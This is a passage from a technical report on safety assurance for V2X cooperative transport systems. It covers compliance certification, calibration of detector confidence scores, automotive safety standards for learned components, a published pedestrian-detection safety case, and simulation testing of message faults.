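The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper on Trustworthiness in Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* (December 2025) reports that manufacturers in Europe currently declare their own compliance rather than having it independently certified. Yet the paper adopts an ISO definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". The consortium is an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations that writes the detailed profiles European stations follow.

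This weakens the signature check, because authorisation is supposed to mean that the station meets the standards. If authorisation rests only on the maker's declaration, the receiver has cryptographic proof of who sent the message, but the claim that the equipment complies is unchecked. The consortium acknowledges the risk of false claims and calls for independent third-party certification.

Its comparison of the two generations of its specifications shows how much is missing.

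| Subject | Release 1 (available) | Release 2 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' accountability | Self-declaration | Compliance testing envisaged |
| Safety | "n.a." | Functional safety and SOTIF |
| Accuracy | Confidence levels for selected data | The same |
| Availability of a single station | No requirement | Requirements possible |

The "n.a." means that a receiver can't infer from a sender's compliance with Release 1 that its carmaker did any safety work, though the carmaker may have done some. If 5GAA's ratings are right, this gap already matters for hard-braking warnings, and it matters more for a car that brakes by itself.

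The accuracy row is also a concern, since Release 2 keeps the same mechanism. Senders state how accurate their data are, and the consortium admits that the industry assumes this accuracy and has no scheme for assessing it. The consortium says accuracy is hard to guarantee because the sensors are in privately owned cars and operate under harsh conditions. This difficulty is a reason for more checking, and the consortium lists audits and standard quality data among the improvements it wants.

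Little has visibly changed since then. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Objectives* (2026), the July 2026 edition of the goals behind Release 1, records "No changes", as every edition has since late 2021. It requires stations to transmit only plausible information but includes no objective for functional safety or SOTIF. The consortium's list of *general documents* shows one later white paper, from May 2026, on bicycle safety.

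The promised safety work is part of Release 2, and the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium has begun to publish documents for it, including a separate one titled *Objectives* (2025). A carmaker that wants to rely on a Release 2 sender should look for specific safety requirements and the name of whoever tested them.

Independent testing of equipment already in service may become easier. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Test Mode (TM) for operational devices* (2025) specifies a test mode for stations in the field. Laboratories normally test only a sample, but this mode could let an inspector examine a unit on its pole.

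### Who issues the certificates

Certification moves the receiver's trust from the sender to the organisation that vouches for it. Laskov's *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* summarised a talk on the European system by the security researcher Q Misell in December 2026. According to the summary, the security architecture is sound but its implementation is not, and the weakest part is the organisations responsible for establishing trust.

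The summary doesn't give the evidence for this, so it isn't enough to judge any particular authority. But the concern is reasonable, because an attacker who tricks an issuer into granting a certificate doesn't need to break into a roadside unit. Adding an ASIL or a sensor class to certificates would make a wrongly issued one more dangerous, because receivers would brake harder in response to messages signed with it.

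### Can a confidence score serve as evidence?

The receiver can use a detector's score, for example 0.9 for a pedestrian, as fast-changing evidence only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 90% of detections scored 0.9 are real pedestrians. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and many are overconfident. NREL found that confidence varied between camera detection algorithms and that their performance depended heavily on the training data. A receiver therefore can't treat 0.9 from one supplier as equal to 0.9 from another.

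Even a score that is calibrated on average may be badly wrong at night, as in this invented example.

| Conditions | Detections with a score of 0.9 | Real pedestrians | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Night | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A supplier could truthfully report perfect calibration at this score even if three in ten of the night-time detections were false. The receiver therefore needs calibration figures for each set of conditions in which it would act on the score.

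Calibration also depends on how common pedestrians are. Suppose that at a busy junction, nine real pedestrians receive a score of 0.9 for every litter bin that does. At a quiet junction with as many bins but a tenth of the pedestrians, the ratio is 0.9 to 1, so only 47% of the detections with that score are real. The detector is the same at both junctions, and nothing in the message shows that the score is less reliable at the quiet one. An operator would have to check the calibration at each site, or at least at each type of site.

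Scores near 1 take the most data to verify, and they are usually the ones a designer wants to use to permit hard braking. If a supplier checks *n* independent detections and all are real, it can be 95% confident that the false share is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Supporting a score of 0.999 therefore takes about 3,000 detections with no errors, and supporting 0.999999 takes about 3 million. Ten images a second of the same person count as roughly one detection because they are not independent.

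Before a receiver relies on a score, its maker should ask the supplier to show:

- whether the score refers to the object's existence, its class or its position
- how often detections at each score are real, by lighting, weather, distance and type of road user
- how many independent scenes the test included, and at which sites
- which software version it covers

Missed pedestrians still have no score, because the detector scores only the objects it finds. A score also doesn't protect against an intruder, who can write any number into the field. Some detectors use more careful methods to estimate their own uncertainty, but they often need several networks or a changed design, which adds computing time at the roadside.

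The most defensible use of a score is to weaken the car's response. A receiver could ignore low-scoring pedestrians or only prepare the brakes for them, and keep its usual braking cap for the rest. If the score is wrong, the car loses some of the benefit of V2X but doesn't brake harder than it would have without the score. Using a high score to raise the cap would make the score part of the safety requirement, and the supplier would have to justify it as rigorously as any other part.

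### Certifying roadside equipment

OmniAir, an industry association, already offers independent certification for roadside units in the United States, but it mostly covers their radios. Bureau Veritas' *V2X leadership*, a page from a company that works in V2X testing, explains that certification verifies connectivity and interoperability against communication standards and allows manufacturers to obtain security credentials. Wallace (2026), in *BlueTOAD Spectra CV RSU Earns OmniAir Certification, Expanding Interoperable V2X Capabilities*, reports a typical case in which an Iteris roadside unit met requirements for interoperability, conformance and security.

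Such a certificate is useful evidence that the unit will encode and sign a pedestrian's position correctly, but it doesn't cover the camera that a city connects to the radio.

OmniAir also has a Sensor Certification Program, which could fill this gap. Commsignia (2026), a V2X supplier taking part in the programme, describes it as a foundation for trust and accurate mapping of the physical world, but its announcement gives no pass criteria. Until buyers have seen the criteria, they can't use the certificate to support a claim about how many pedestrians a camera misses.

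The announcement also introduces a platform that merges data from cameras, lidar and connected vehicles into what Commsignia calls a single validated "ground truth". Engineers normally use that term for the reference data they test a system against. A merged estimate can be better than any one sensor's, but the receiver needs to know which sensors contributed and whether they were independent.

For the pedestrian service, a useful sensor certificate would give the position error and how often the sensor misses pedestrians or reports ones that aren't there, all for specified distances, light, weather and mounting height. The carmaker could then compare the position error with the 1.2 m that the crash geometry allows. An installer would still have to confirm the figures on site, because the certificate can't account for a parked van blocking the view or a badly aimed camera.

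### The missing standard

ETSI's work item TR 103 917, which is to cover functional safety for V2X use cases and applications, could bring these pieces together. In 2025, 5GAA named the working group responsible for it as a good candidate to take up the mutual-trust proposal. TR 103 917 wasn't among the publications listed in ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS) Activity Report 2023*, and no published version appears to be publicly available as of December 2026. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Framework; Basic principles; Release 2* (2026) refers to the part of ISO 26262 that covers ASIL decomposition, but that reference doesn't give a sender a way to show its ASIL to a receiver.

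Even once TR 103 917 is published, it won't be binding, because ETSI technical reports are only informative. A message field or certificate for safety evidence would need a further specification, and equipped vehicles would then take years to reach the road.

In the meantime, a carmaker can make private agreements with cities. It could allow stronger braking only in response to cameras at junctions where the city has shown it test results, promised to report software changes and agreed to regular inspections. The car would store a list of those cameras, treat every other sender as unproven and keep the braking cap for it. This is practical for a few hundred fixed cameras whose identities don't need to be secret, but it works poorly for the hard-braking warning, where the senders are private cars with changing pseudonyms.

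## Arguing that a learned component is safe enough

A carmaker that lets its cars slow down in response to a city's camera has to explain why the city's test results justify this. Engineers give this explanation in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Five standards help engineers make this argument for a learned component, but all five leave gaps when the component is in a roadside unit.

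### What the standards cover

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Current edition and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions | Poor performance of a system that works as built | 2018; new edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from poor performance, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions and attacks | 2022; second edition at working-draft stage |
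| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles | Hazard analysis; development of AI outside the vehicle | 2024; successor series begun |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on vehicle electronics | Systems outside the vehicle | 2021; second edition planned |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives unsupervised, with the infrastructure it relies on | Driving that a human supervises | 2023 |

Most detector errors fall outside ISO 26262, because a detector that misses a person is usually working as built. ISO's draft of the next edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, whose ballot opened on 14 October 2026, still excludes "nominal performance" from its scope.

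ISO 21448 does cover the missed pedestrian. In its model, a hazard starts with a "triggering condition", something in the scene that exposes a weakness in the system. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The weakness can lie in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range, or in the specification, such as a failure to consider an unusual road sign. The analysis has to include any V2X information that can affect safety, so a carmaker must consider the errors of a detector it doesn't own.

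Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult in plain view in daylight | Someone in dark clothes at night |
| Unknown | Situations nobody has considered, but which the system handles | Situations nobody has considered, in which the system fails |

Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long test drives, and add each one they find to the known ones. Developers can't list the scenarios they haven't found, so they have to estimate how likely those are to cause harm.

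ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, build datasets to match them, analyse possible errors, test the system and monitor it in use. They must approve it again after retraining. The standard describes AI as too varied, and changing too quickly, for detailed requirements, so each project has to write its own safety argument. Conformity shows that a developer followed a suitable process, but the standard sets no minimum share of pedestrians that a detector must find.

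According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still applies to conventional software that is part of an AI system. If the roadside camera were in a car, ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to its neural network, and ISO 26262 to the program that converts image positions into map positions.

To guard against attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), requires engineers to analyse threats and protect the vehicle from the first concept until support ends. Engineers may consider external systems, such as servers, but the standard leaves those systems out of scope. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) reports that the next edition will also leave them out. Its development was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

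UL 4600 comes closest to covering a connected service as a whole. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) counts infrastructure and services as part of the assessed product if its safety relies on them. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends UL 4600 for higher automation, where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough. But UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, so it doesn't cover either running example in the cars on sale today. A carmaker can still use its lists of topics that a safety case should address.

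The revisions of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 will arrive too late for a project that starts now. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the working draft of the new ISO 21448, keeps the scope of the first edition. Two parts of a successor to ISO/PAS 8800 entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Later parts are meant to cover specific methods such as machine learning. Work on a report that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

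### Why learned components are hard to certify

A rule such as "never brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for an unconfirmed report" is a complete specification, because a tester can compare any output with the limit. Nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume and someone hidden behind the mattress they are carrying, but exclude a shop-window dummy. It would also have to work for images. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call this an open challenge, because requirements describe objects by their meaning while a neural network processes pixels (*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on an expert seminar in April 2024).

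Developers use labelled images in place of a definition of a pedestrian. If those images include no wheelchair users, the specification has a gap that nobody can find by reading the documents. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore calls for developers to link each safety requirement to requirements on the data. For example, a requirement to detect children at dusk should lead to a minimum number of images of children at dusk. Examples of things that aren't pedestrians are harder to specify, because the list is endless. Borg and colleagues found that simulated images are a particularly weak source of these examples, since a simulator contains only the objects, such as litter bins, that somebody has modelled.

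Failures also cluster in rare conditions, where they have little effect on the average. Suppose a test includes 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in wheelchairs. A detector that misses 60% of the wheelchair users and 1% of the other pedestrians still detects 98.7% of all pedestrians.

An inspector can't make up for these gaps by reading the software. The program that runs a network is short and easy to review, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Researchers can sometimes work out what an individual neuron responds to, but this doesn't prove that the network will detect the next pedestrian.

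Retraining can invalidate the evidence that a network is safe. When engineers change one line of a conventional program, they can usually trace which functions it affects and retest those, but retraining can change every number in the network. Suppose the old version missed 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 150. The new version may find 120 people the old one missed but miss 70 the old one found. If many of those 70 are children at one crossing, that crossing has become more dangerous even though the overall miss rate has fallen.

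### When another organisation owns the component

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists roadside detection as an example of something outside the vehicle that directly affects its safety. The carmaker has to consider how its own AI interacts with such a detector, but the document doesn't cover the detector's development. ISO suggests using the document as a reference in other fields that lack guidance, so a city could require it in a tender. ISO 21448 also refers to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics. IEC 61508 has its own integrity levels, with no official conversion to ASILs, so a carmaker would still have to argue that the detector's level is high enough.

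The carmaker also lacks access to much of the evidence, because the supplier has the training images, the development records and the network itself. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that companies treat training data as a competitive advantage, which makes their models harder to evaluate. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) raises the same problem for carmakers that build another company's language model into their vehicles. It constructs a safety argument about delayed steering and finds the current solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models.

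Retraining one company's component can also affect another company's product. Suppose a carmaker trains its fusion software on reports from a city's detector that rarely gives a score above 0.9, and the city then installs a retrained version that often does. The car's unchanged software now receives inputs unlike those in its training and may rely on them too much. The agreement between the city and the carmaker therefore needs to cover detector updates, even those that look like improvements.

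### A published safety case

Borg and colleagues' SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians on country roads, and it is probably the most useful public example for the roadside camera. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle, but they published the software, the data and the complete safety case for its learned component. The car's radar finds objects on a collision course. If an object is less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If the network detects one, the car brakes at full force.

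The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method whose six stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, the training, independent tests and integration into the vehicle. Each stage ends in a partial argument, and the six stages together require 34 items of evidence. This is a large safety case for one function in very restricted conditions, and it doesn't deal with attacks.

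The hazard analysis found the same two dangers as in the roadside example. The team judged that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance of counteracting unnecessary braking. The driver can't compensate for a miss either when the pedestrian is behind the van.

SMIRK's numerical requirements show what a specification for a detector can look like:

- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
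- It makes no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of five-image sequences, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
- It places each pedestrian within 0.5 m of their true position.

The rule for sequences is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would satisfy the rule in only 96% of sequences, and it would need a miss rate of about 3% to reach 99%. If misses lasted for whole sequences, it would need a miss rate of 1%. The rule therefore limits the long misses that matter most for safety.

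SMIRK's limit on false detections wouldn't be strict enough for a roadside camera. In SMIRK, the network's detections matter only when the radar has already found something in the car's way. A roadside camera that takes ten images a second around the clock could make 864 false detections a day and still meet the limit.

The developers also learned that choosing the final network is a safety decision. They compared candidates with a formula that weighs misses against false detections, so whoever sets the formula's weights decides which error the product will make more often.

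### A safety case for the roadside camera

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises earlier work on arguments for learned components because it leaves open how they fit into the safety case for the whole system. For the roadside camera, it is better to start with the whole service. The main claim could be:

*At this junction, by day and without fog, cars that travel at up to 50 km/h and slow for the camera's reports injure fewer people than they would without the service.*

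Engineers call such a comparison a positive risk balance, and it is one of several accepted ways to decide whether a risk is reasonable. The claim assumes that the car slows at no more than 3.5 m/s² until its own sensors confirm the pedestrian, and it depends on seven others.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| No fault or false report makes a car exceed the braking limit | Proof and fault tests of the program that enforces it, developed to ASIL C | Carmaker |
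| On any day, false reports slow no more than one passing car in 1,000 | The unit's messages, compared with video | City |
| Slowing unnecessarily very rarely injures anyone | Following distances, reaction times and collisions | Nobody yet |
| The detector finds at least 90% of hidden pedestrians in each major group | Tests at the site with adults, children, wheelchair users and others | Supplier and city |
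| Position error and delay together make a pedestrian seem less than 1.2 m too far away | Comparison with accurately measured positions; clock checks | City |
| Cars and drivers are no less careful when no report arrives | Rules in the car's software; speeds before and after launch | Carmaker and city |
| The unit is still in the condition in which it passed the tests | Inspections, signed updates and a security assessment | City and supplier |

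*Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors* (2023) presents a method for assessing how well roadside equipment detects and tracks road users, which could provide part of the evidence on accuracy.

A rough calculation helps to find the weakest link. Suppose that, without the service, a car would hit a hidden pedestrian once in 10 million passes, and that the service prevents 90% of these collisions. At one false report per 1,000 passes, cars would slow unnecessarily 10,000 times in the same 10 million passes. If all injuries count equally, the main claim holds only if an unnecessary slowdown injures someone less often than

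0.9 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 time in 11,000

These rates are invented, but the calculation shows how much each one matters. If the service prevented only 70% of the collisions, the limit would tighten slightly, to 1 in 14,000. If a litter bin triggered a false report that slowed every car, the limit would tighten to 1 in 11 million. Persistent false reports damage this argument far more than a modest number of missed pedestrians, so the second sub-claim has to hold every day, not just on average.

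The relatively low requirement for finding pedestrians also makes the tests manageable. A supplier can show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 90% of a group by testing 29 independent pedestrians without a miss.

The argument is weakest on the harm from unnecessary slowdowns. In the earlier calculation, an attentive driver 12.5 m behind stayed about 6 m clear, but a driver looking at a phone might not. Showing that fewer than 1 in 11,000 slowdowns injures anyone would take about 33,000 slowdowns without an injury. With 5,000 equipped cars a day and one false report per 1,000 passes, collecting that many would take 18 years at one junction, or about two months at 100 junctions. Few places have that many equipped cars yet. A carmaker could start with a lower braking limit and raise it as the data accumulate.

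The comparison with driving without the service also has an ethical weakness. Total injuries may fall even if the detector rarely finds wheelchair users, but they would benefit little. They could even be worse off if drivers come to rely on the warnings. Separate requirements for each group reduce this problem.

### Hazards from parts rated QM

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers often take a QM rating to mean that the part can't cause harm. The team works at Qualcomm, which makes chips for driver assistance.

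The paper examines in detail a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception system checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the system mistakenly locates it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrong path into another vehicle.

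Under ISO 26262, the team rates this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. It reasons that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. The team traces the hazard to something the network failed to learn and adds a requirement to confirm the car's location with diverse sensors.

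It also derives numerical requirements as a proof of concept, but such numbers can easily conflict. One requires the system to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires it to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, ten hours contain at least 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors.

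The limit of one error in ten hours may not be strict enough either. At 100 km/h it allows one error per 1,000 km, while the paper's illustrative safety target is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, no more than one error in 1,000 could lead to such an event, and the paper doesn't show this.

A defender of the QM rating could reasonably reply that ISO 21448 already applies to functions rated QM, so the case shows that the standards were misread, not that they are flawed. The team also assumes, without measuring it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. An assessment might find the risk acceptable because the situation is rare, which is also why ISO 26262 rates it QM. Almost every driving function could hurt someone in some situation, and fully analyzing each one would take engineers away from the more dangerous ones.

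The reply is right about the missing measurement, but rarity offers less protection against a learned component's errors than against malfunctions. A random hardware fault harms someone only if it coincides with the dangerous situation, while a learned component's error can be caused by the situation itself. If a driver meets the confusing road twice a year, a fault present for one hour in 10 million will hardly ever coincide with it, but a network that misreads the road may do so both times, which would mean two million wrong offers a year across a million cars.

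A short assessment of every learned component seems a reasonable compromise, with a full analysis only if the assessment finds a plausible way the component could hurt someone. For a roadside detector that only triggers an icon well ahead of the hazard, the assessment could end quickly. It would have to start again if a carmaker began to use the detector's reports for braking.

### Ways to avoid certifying the network

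Engineers can leave part of the safety argument to something simpler than the network.

| Approach | What it can establish | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime uncertainty | An average miss rate, or a sign that an image is unfamiliar | Networks of any size, for data like those used to set it up |
| Formal bounds | That a network obeys a rule for every input in a defined set | Broad rules for networks of a few hundred neurons; small image changes for much larger ones |
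| Verified monitor | That no output breaks a written rule without a response | Research systems; rules simple enough to write down |
| Limited authority | That a wrong output can do only limited harm | Driver assistance in production cars |

Runtime uncertainty methods estimate how much to trust each output. Conformal prediction, for example, can turn a detector's scores into a guarantee. An operator records the scores of 499 pedestrians at the junction, counting zero for anyone the detector missed entirely, and sets the detection threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 500. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 10 in 500, or 2%.

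This works without access to the network, which suits a carmaker or city that bought the detector. But the 2% is an average, so the miss rate for children could be much higher, and the guarantee fails if people in winter carry umbrellas and wear heavy coats that were absent from the summer sample. If the detector entirely missed ten or more of the 499 people, no threshold can achieve 2%. The method also sets no limit on false detections.

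Another method runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the output is uncertain. Five networks on one processor would take 0.75 s, compared with 0.15 s for one, which is longer than the 0.67 s available in the pedestrian example. SMIRK instead has a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike its training data. This can catch an unfamiliar object, but a litter bin that looks like the pedestrians in the training images would pass.

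Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined set, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved safety properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, while a high-definition colour image contains about 6.2 million. Later tools can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that very small changes to a given image, such as slightly different light, don't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, so it can also hold for an image in which the network mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian.

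The experts at the 2024 seminar thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. Troubitsyna and colleagues report more success with formal modelling of software that makes decisions and plans paths, and they recommend formally modelling the monitors and protective "wrappers" around a network.

A verified monitor is a conventional program that checks the network's outputs against formal rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, in which each safety goal can be traced to a formal rule and then to a record of the monitor's decisions. In the roadside unit, one rule could be that a pedestrian in the road must stay on the object list until they reach the other side. If the detector loses someone halfway across, the monitor can keep them on the list for a few seconds. A proof can show that the monitor always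 enforces this rule, but not that the rules cover every dangerous error, such as the misclassified litter bin.

ISO 21448 suggests a way to choose the limit on a system's authority. In its example, a lane-keeping system intervenes when it shouldn't. Engineers can set the system's maximum force by comparing its sideways push with that of a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. A carmaker could do the same for the roadside camera. Drivers cope every day with cars that slow down to turn or park, so measurements of how hard those cars brake could justify a limit and provide some of the missing evidence on unnecessary slowdowns.

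This argument still holds after retraining, which makes it the best starting point for a detector that the carmaker can't inspect. But gentle slowing no longer prevents the collision at 60 km/h, so a city that wants full protection on faster roads needs much stronger evidence about the network itself.

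## Testing the whole chain from message to crash

The safety case for the roadside camera includes a claim about injuries, but most published tests of shared perception cover only the detector or the radio. In an open-loop test, engineers feed stored data to a system and compare its output with the ground truth. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the messages it receives, its movements change the scene, and engineers count collisions.

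### Why detection and delivery scores are not enough

Guo and colleagues tested cooperative detectors on stored scenes and in the simulated drives described earlier, where at least a quarter of routes had a collision even with good data. On the stored scenes, three of the four designs later used in the drives reached an average precision of 0.96 with lidar. During the drives, precision was only 0.44 to 0.61. The drives used a different test platform, which may explain part of the drop.

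Standard detection scores also count every error equally, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so missing a car on the far side of a car park lowers the score as much as missing a pedestrian in the road. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) raises a similar objection to scores that cover only hidden objects, because finding more of them doesn't necessarily make the vehicle safer.

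Detection rates and collision prevention can differ widely, depending on where cameras are placed. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulated scenes from Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-safety programme, with 12 roadside cameras around one junction. In a scene where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles, at least one camera detected the pedestrian in 98.93% of images. But individual cameras ranged from preventing every collision to preventing none, mostly because of where they pointed. The car's own camera prevented about 66% of collisions.

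Even these collision figures come from an open-loop test, in which no simulated car braked. The team counted a collision as avoided if the pedestrian appeared in three successive images before the last moment for emergency braking. They allowed 25 ms for processing and communication, compared with 0.2 s in the earlier roadside example, a difference of 2.4 m of travel at 50 km/h. They also scored only real pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector with many false detections could have scored just as well.

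*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) converts a detection score into an estimated crash rate. In one case, cooperative perception lowers the estimate for an intersection from 7.67 to 3.32 collisions a year. The conversion assumes a linear relationship between the score and the crash rate, which nobody has measured for such a system. The paper calls for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

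Delivery rates are no better a guide, since a false message can also arrive on time.

### Paired runs

A collision in a closed-loop test may be caused by a bad message or by traffic that was dangerous anyway. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues simulate two versions of the same car in LAST-V2X. One acts on the messages it receives, and the other on the true state of the traffic. Both have the same software, route and starting speed. Other vehicles don't react to the second car, so it can't disturb the scene. The team attributes the danger to communication only if the first car is unsafe and the second is safe.

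A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a structured scenario. Conventional code then checks whether the requested fault could have an effect. For example, it rejects a test that drops too few messages to exceed the age budget. The scenario runs in the CARLA simulator in 50 ms steps. At each step, a radio model determines which messages arrive, a fault program may alter them, and the car's software acts on the result. The available faults are lost messages, bursts of losses, delays, wrong timestamps, frozen content, wrong positions, and lanes matched to the wrong traffic signal.

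The team first ran 100 ordinary scenes without faults, covering six warning functions in eight simulated towns. The method found no communication-caused failures. A test that found such failures when communication was working would be useless. With true information, the ghost kept at least half a metre more distance in 33 of the 79 scenes with a measurable gap to another vehicle.

The method needs the ghost car. Across these scenes and 12 fault tests, a monitor that checked only for decisions based on incorrect information would have raised 60 alarms, 59 of them false.

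### Wrong but current information

The team then wrote 50 fault tests, some of them deliberately weak or badly timed. Only 7 caused a failure at first. In most of the others, messages were missing or late, and the car's software detected this and fell back to safe behaviour. For example, if the red-light warning function has no signal data, it stops the car at the last point where it can still stop comfortably. A frozen green light with a new timestamp doesn't trigger this fallback, so the car keeps going.

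This ranking of faults depends on the car's fallback when signal data disappears. If the car kept its speed, many lost messages would cause failures, so a carmaker has to repeat the comparison with its own software.

To make the other 43 tests more effective, an automatic search tried up to 120 variants of each, changing the timing, speeds and strength of the fault. It found failures in 23 of the tests, typically after 8 runs. Separately, the language model rewrote the test descriptions after reading what had happened. This produced failures in 8 tests, including 2 that the search had missed, bringing the total to 32 out of 50.

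In one of the rewritten tests, the traffic-light data originally froze after the car had decided to stop. When the freeze lasted through the decision, the car with the false data entered the junction on red, while the ghost stopped. Starting the freeze a few seconds too late can also hide the danger, because the data may then freeze at yellow, and the car usually stops for yellow. A test that injects a fault at a random moment and produces no crash therefore provides very little evidence that the fault is harmless.

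The team chose the tests and then searched for failures, so 7 in 50 and 32 in 50 are not failure rates. The team also simplified each failure by removing or weakening faults while the failure still occurred, and in every case a single fault was enough to cause it. But the search could shift a reported position by up to 40 m, so this result provides little evidence about combinations of small errors, such as the 0.3 s delay and 1 m position error in the pedestrian example.

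### The relayed brake warning

In the study's relayed brake warning, the third vehicle is out of the braking car's radio range. In one of the settings, the second vehicle has no V2X radio.

| Second vehicle | Third vehicle brakes after | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Relays the warning | 1.5 s | 0 of 10 |
| Receives it but doesn't relay it | 3.5 s | 7 of 10 |
| Has no V2X radio | 4.2 s | 9 of 10 |

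A difference as large as that between 0 and 7 would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, so the benefit of the relay in this scene is clear. The difference between 7 and 9 could easily be due to chance. The minimum gap was 22.7 m with the relay and 0.1 m without it.

In a second experiment, two cars approached a junction on crossing paths. When both had V2X, the car arriving later gave way in all ten runs. When only one had it, the cars touched in two of ten runs, the same number as when neither did. The equipped car gained nothing because the other sent no messages.

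### What the study leaves out

All these results come from simulation, and most scenes ran only once. The parameter search, which found most of the failures, used a simplified substitute for CARLA. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they simulated aren't based on comprehensive field measurements and that their warning functions follow simpler rules than those in real products.

The simulated messages carry traffic-light data, junction layouts and vehicles' own positions, so the simulation involves no learned detector. To cover the roadside camera example, a tester would have to add detection errors in which pedestrians are missed, invented or misplaced.

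The other gap is that, for the two functions that respond to a vehicle ahead, the study counts a collision only if the test car hits that vehicle. A car that brakes for a false warning and gets hit from behind would pass, although this failure has the highest hazard rating. To include it, a tester must add traffic behind the car and count rear impacts. The ghost must then be a separate full simulation, because the driver behind can't react to a ghost.

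### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a dangerous failure occurs at an average rate of *r* per hour, independently of earlier failures. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). If *rn* is 3, that chance is about 5%. A test with no failures in *n* hours therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about

3 ÷ n

The hardware target for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so demonstrating an equally low rate by driving would take 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars each driving an hour a day would need 82 years. One failure during that time would raise the total needed to about 47 million hours.

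The formula also assumes that the system stays the same and that the test drives resemble later use. If engineers retrained the detector, they would have to restart the count unless they could show that the old evidence still applies. Test drives made only in summer would provide little evidence of how the system performs in winter.

The same rule applies to scenes and passes. No false findings in 100 scenes supports a rate below about 3%. With very small samples the rule slightly overestimates the upper limit, but ten runs without a collision still can't rule out a collision rate of 26%. Repeated runs may also be nearly identical. In each of Hasan and colleagues' settings, the time to collision varied by only about 0.02 s across ten runs, so ten runs gave little more information than one.

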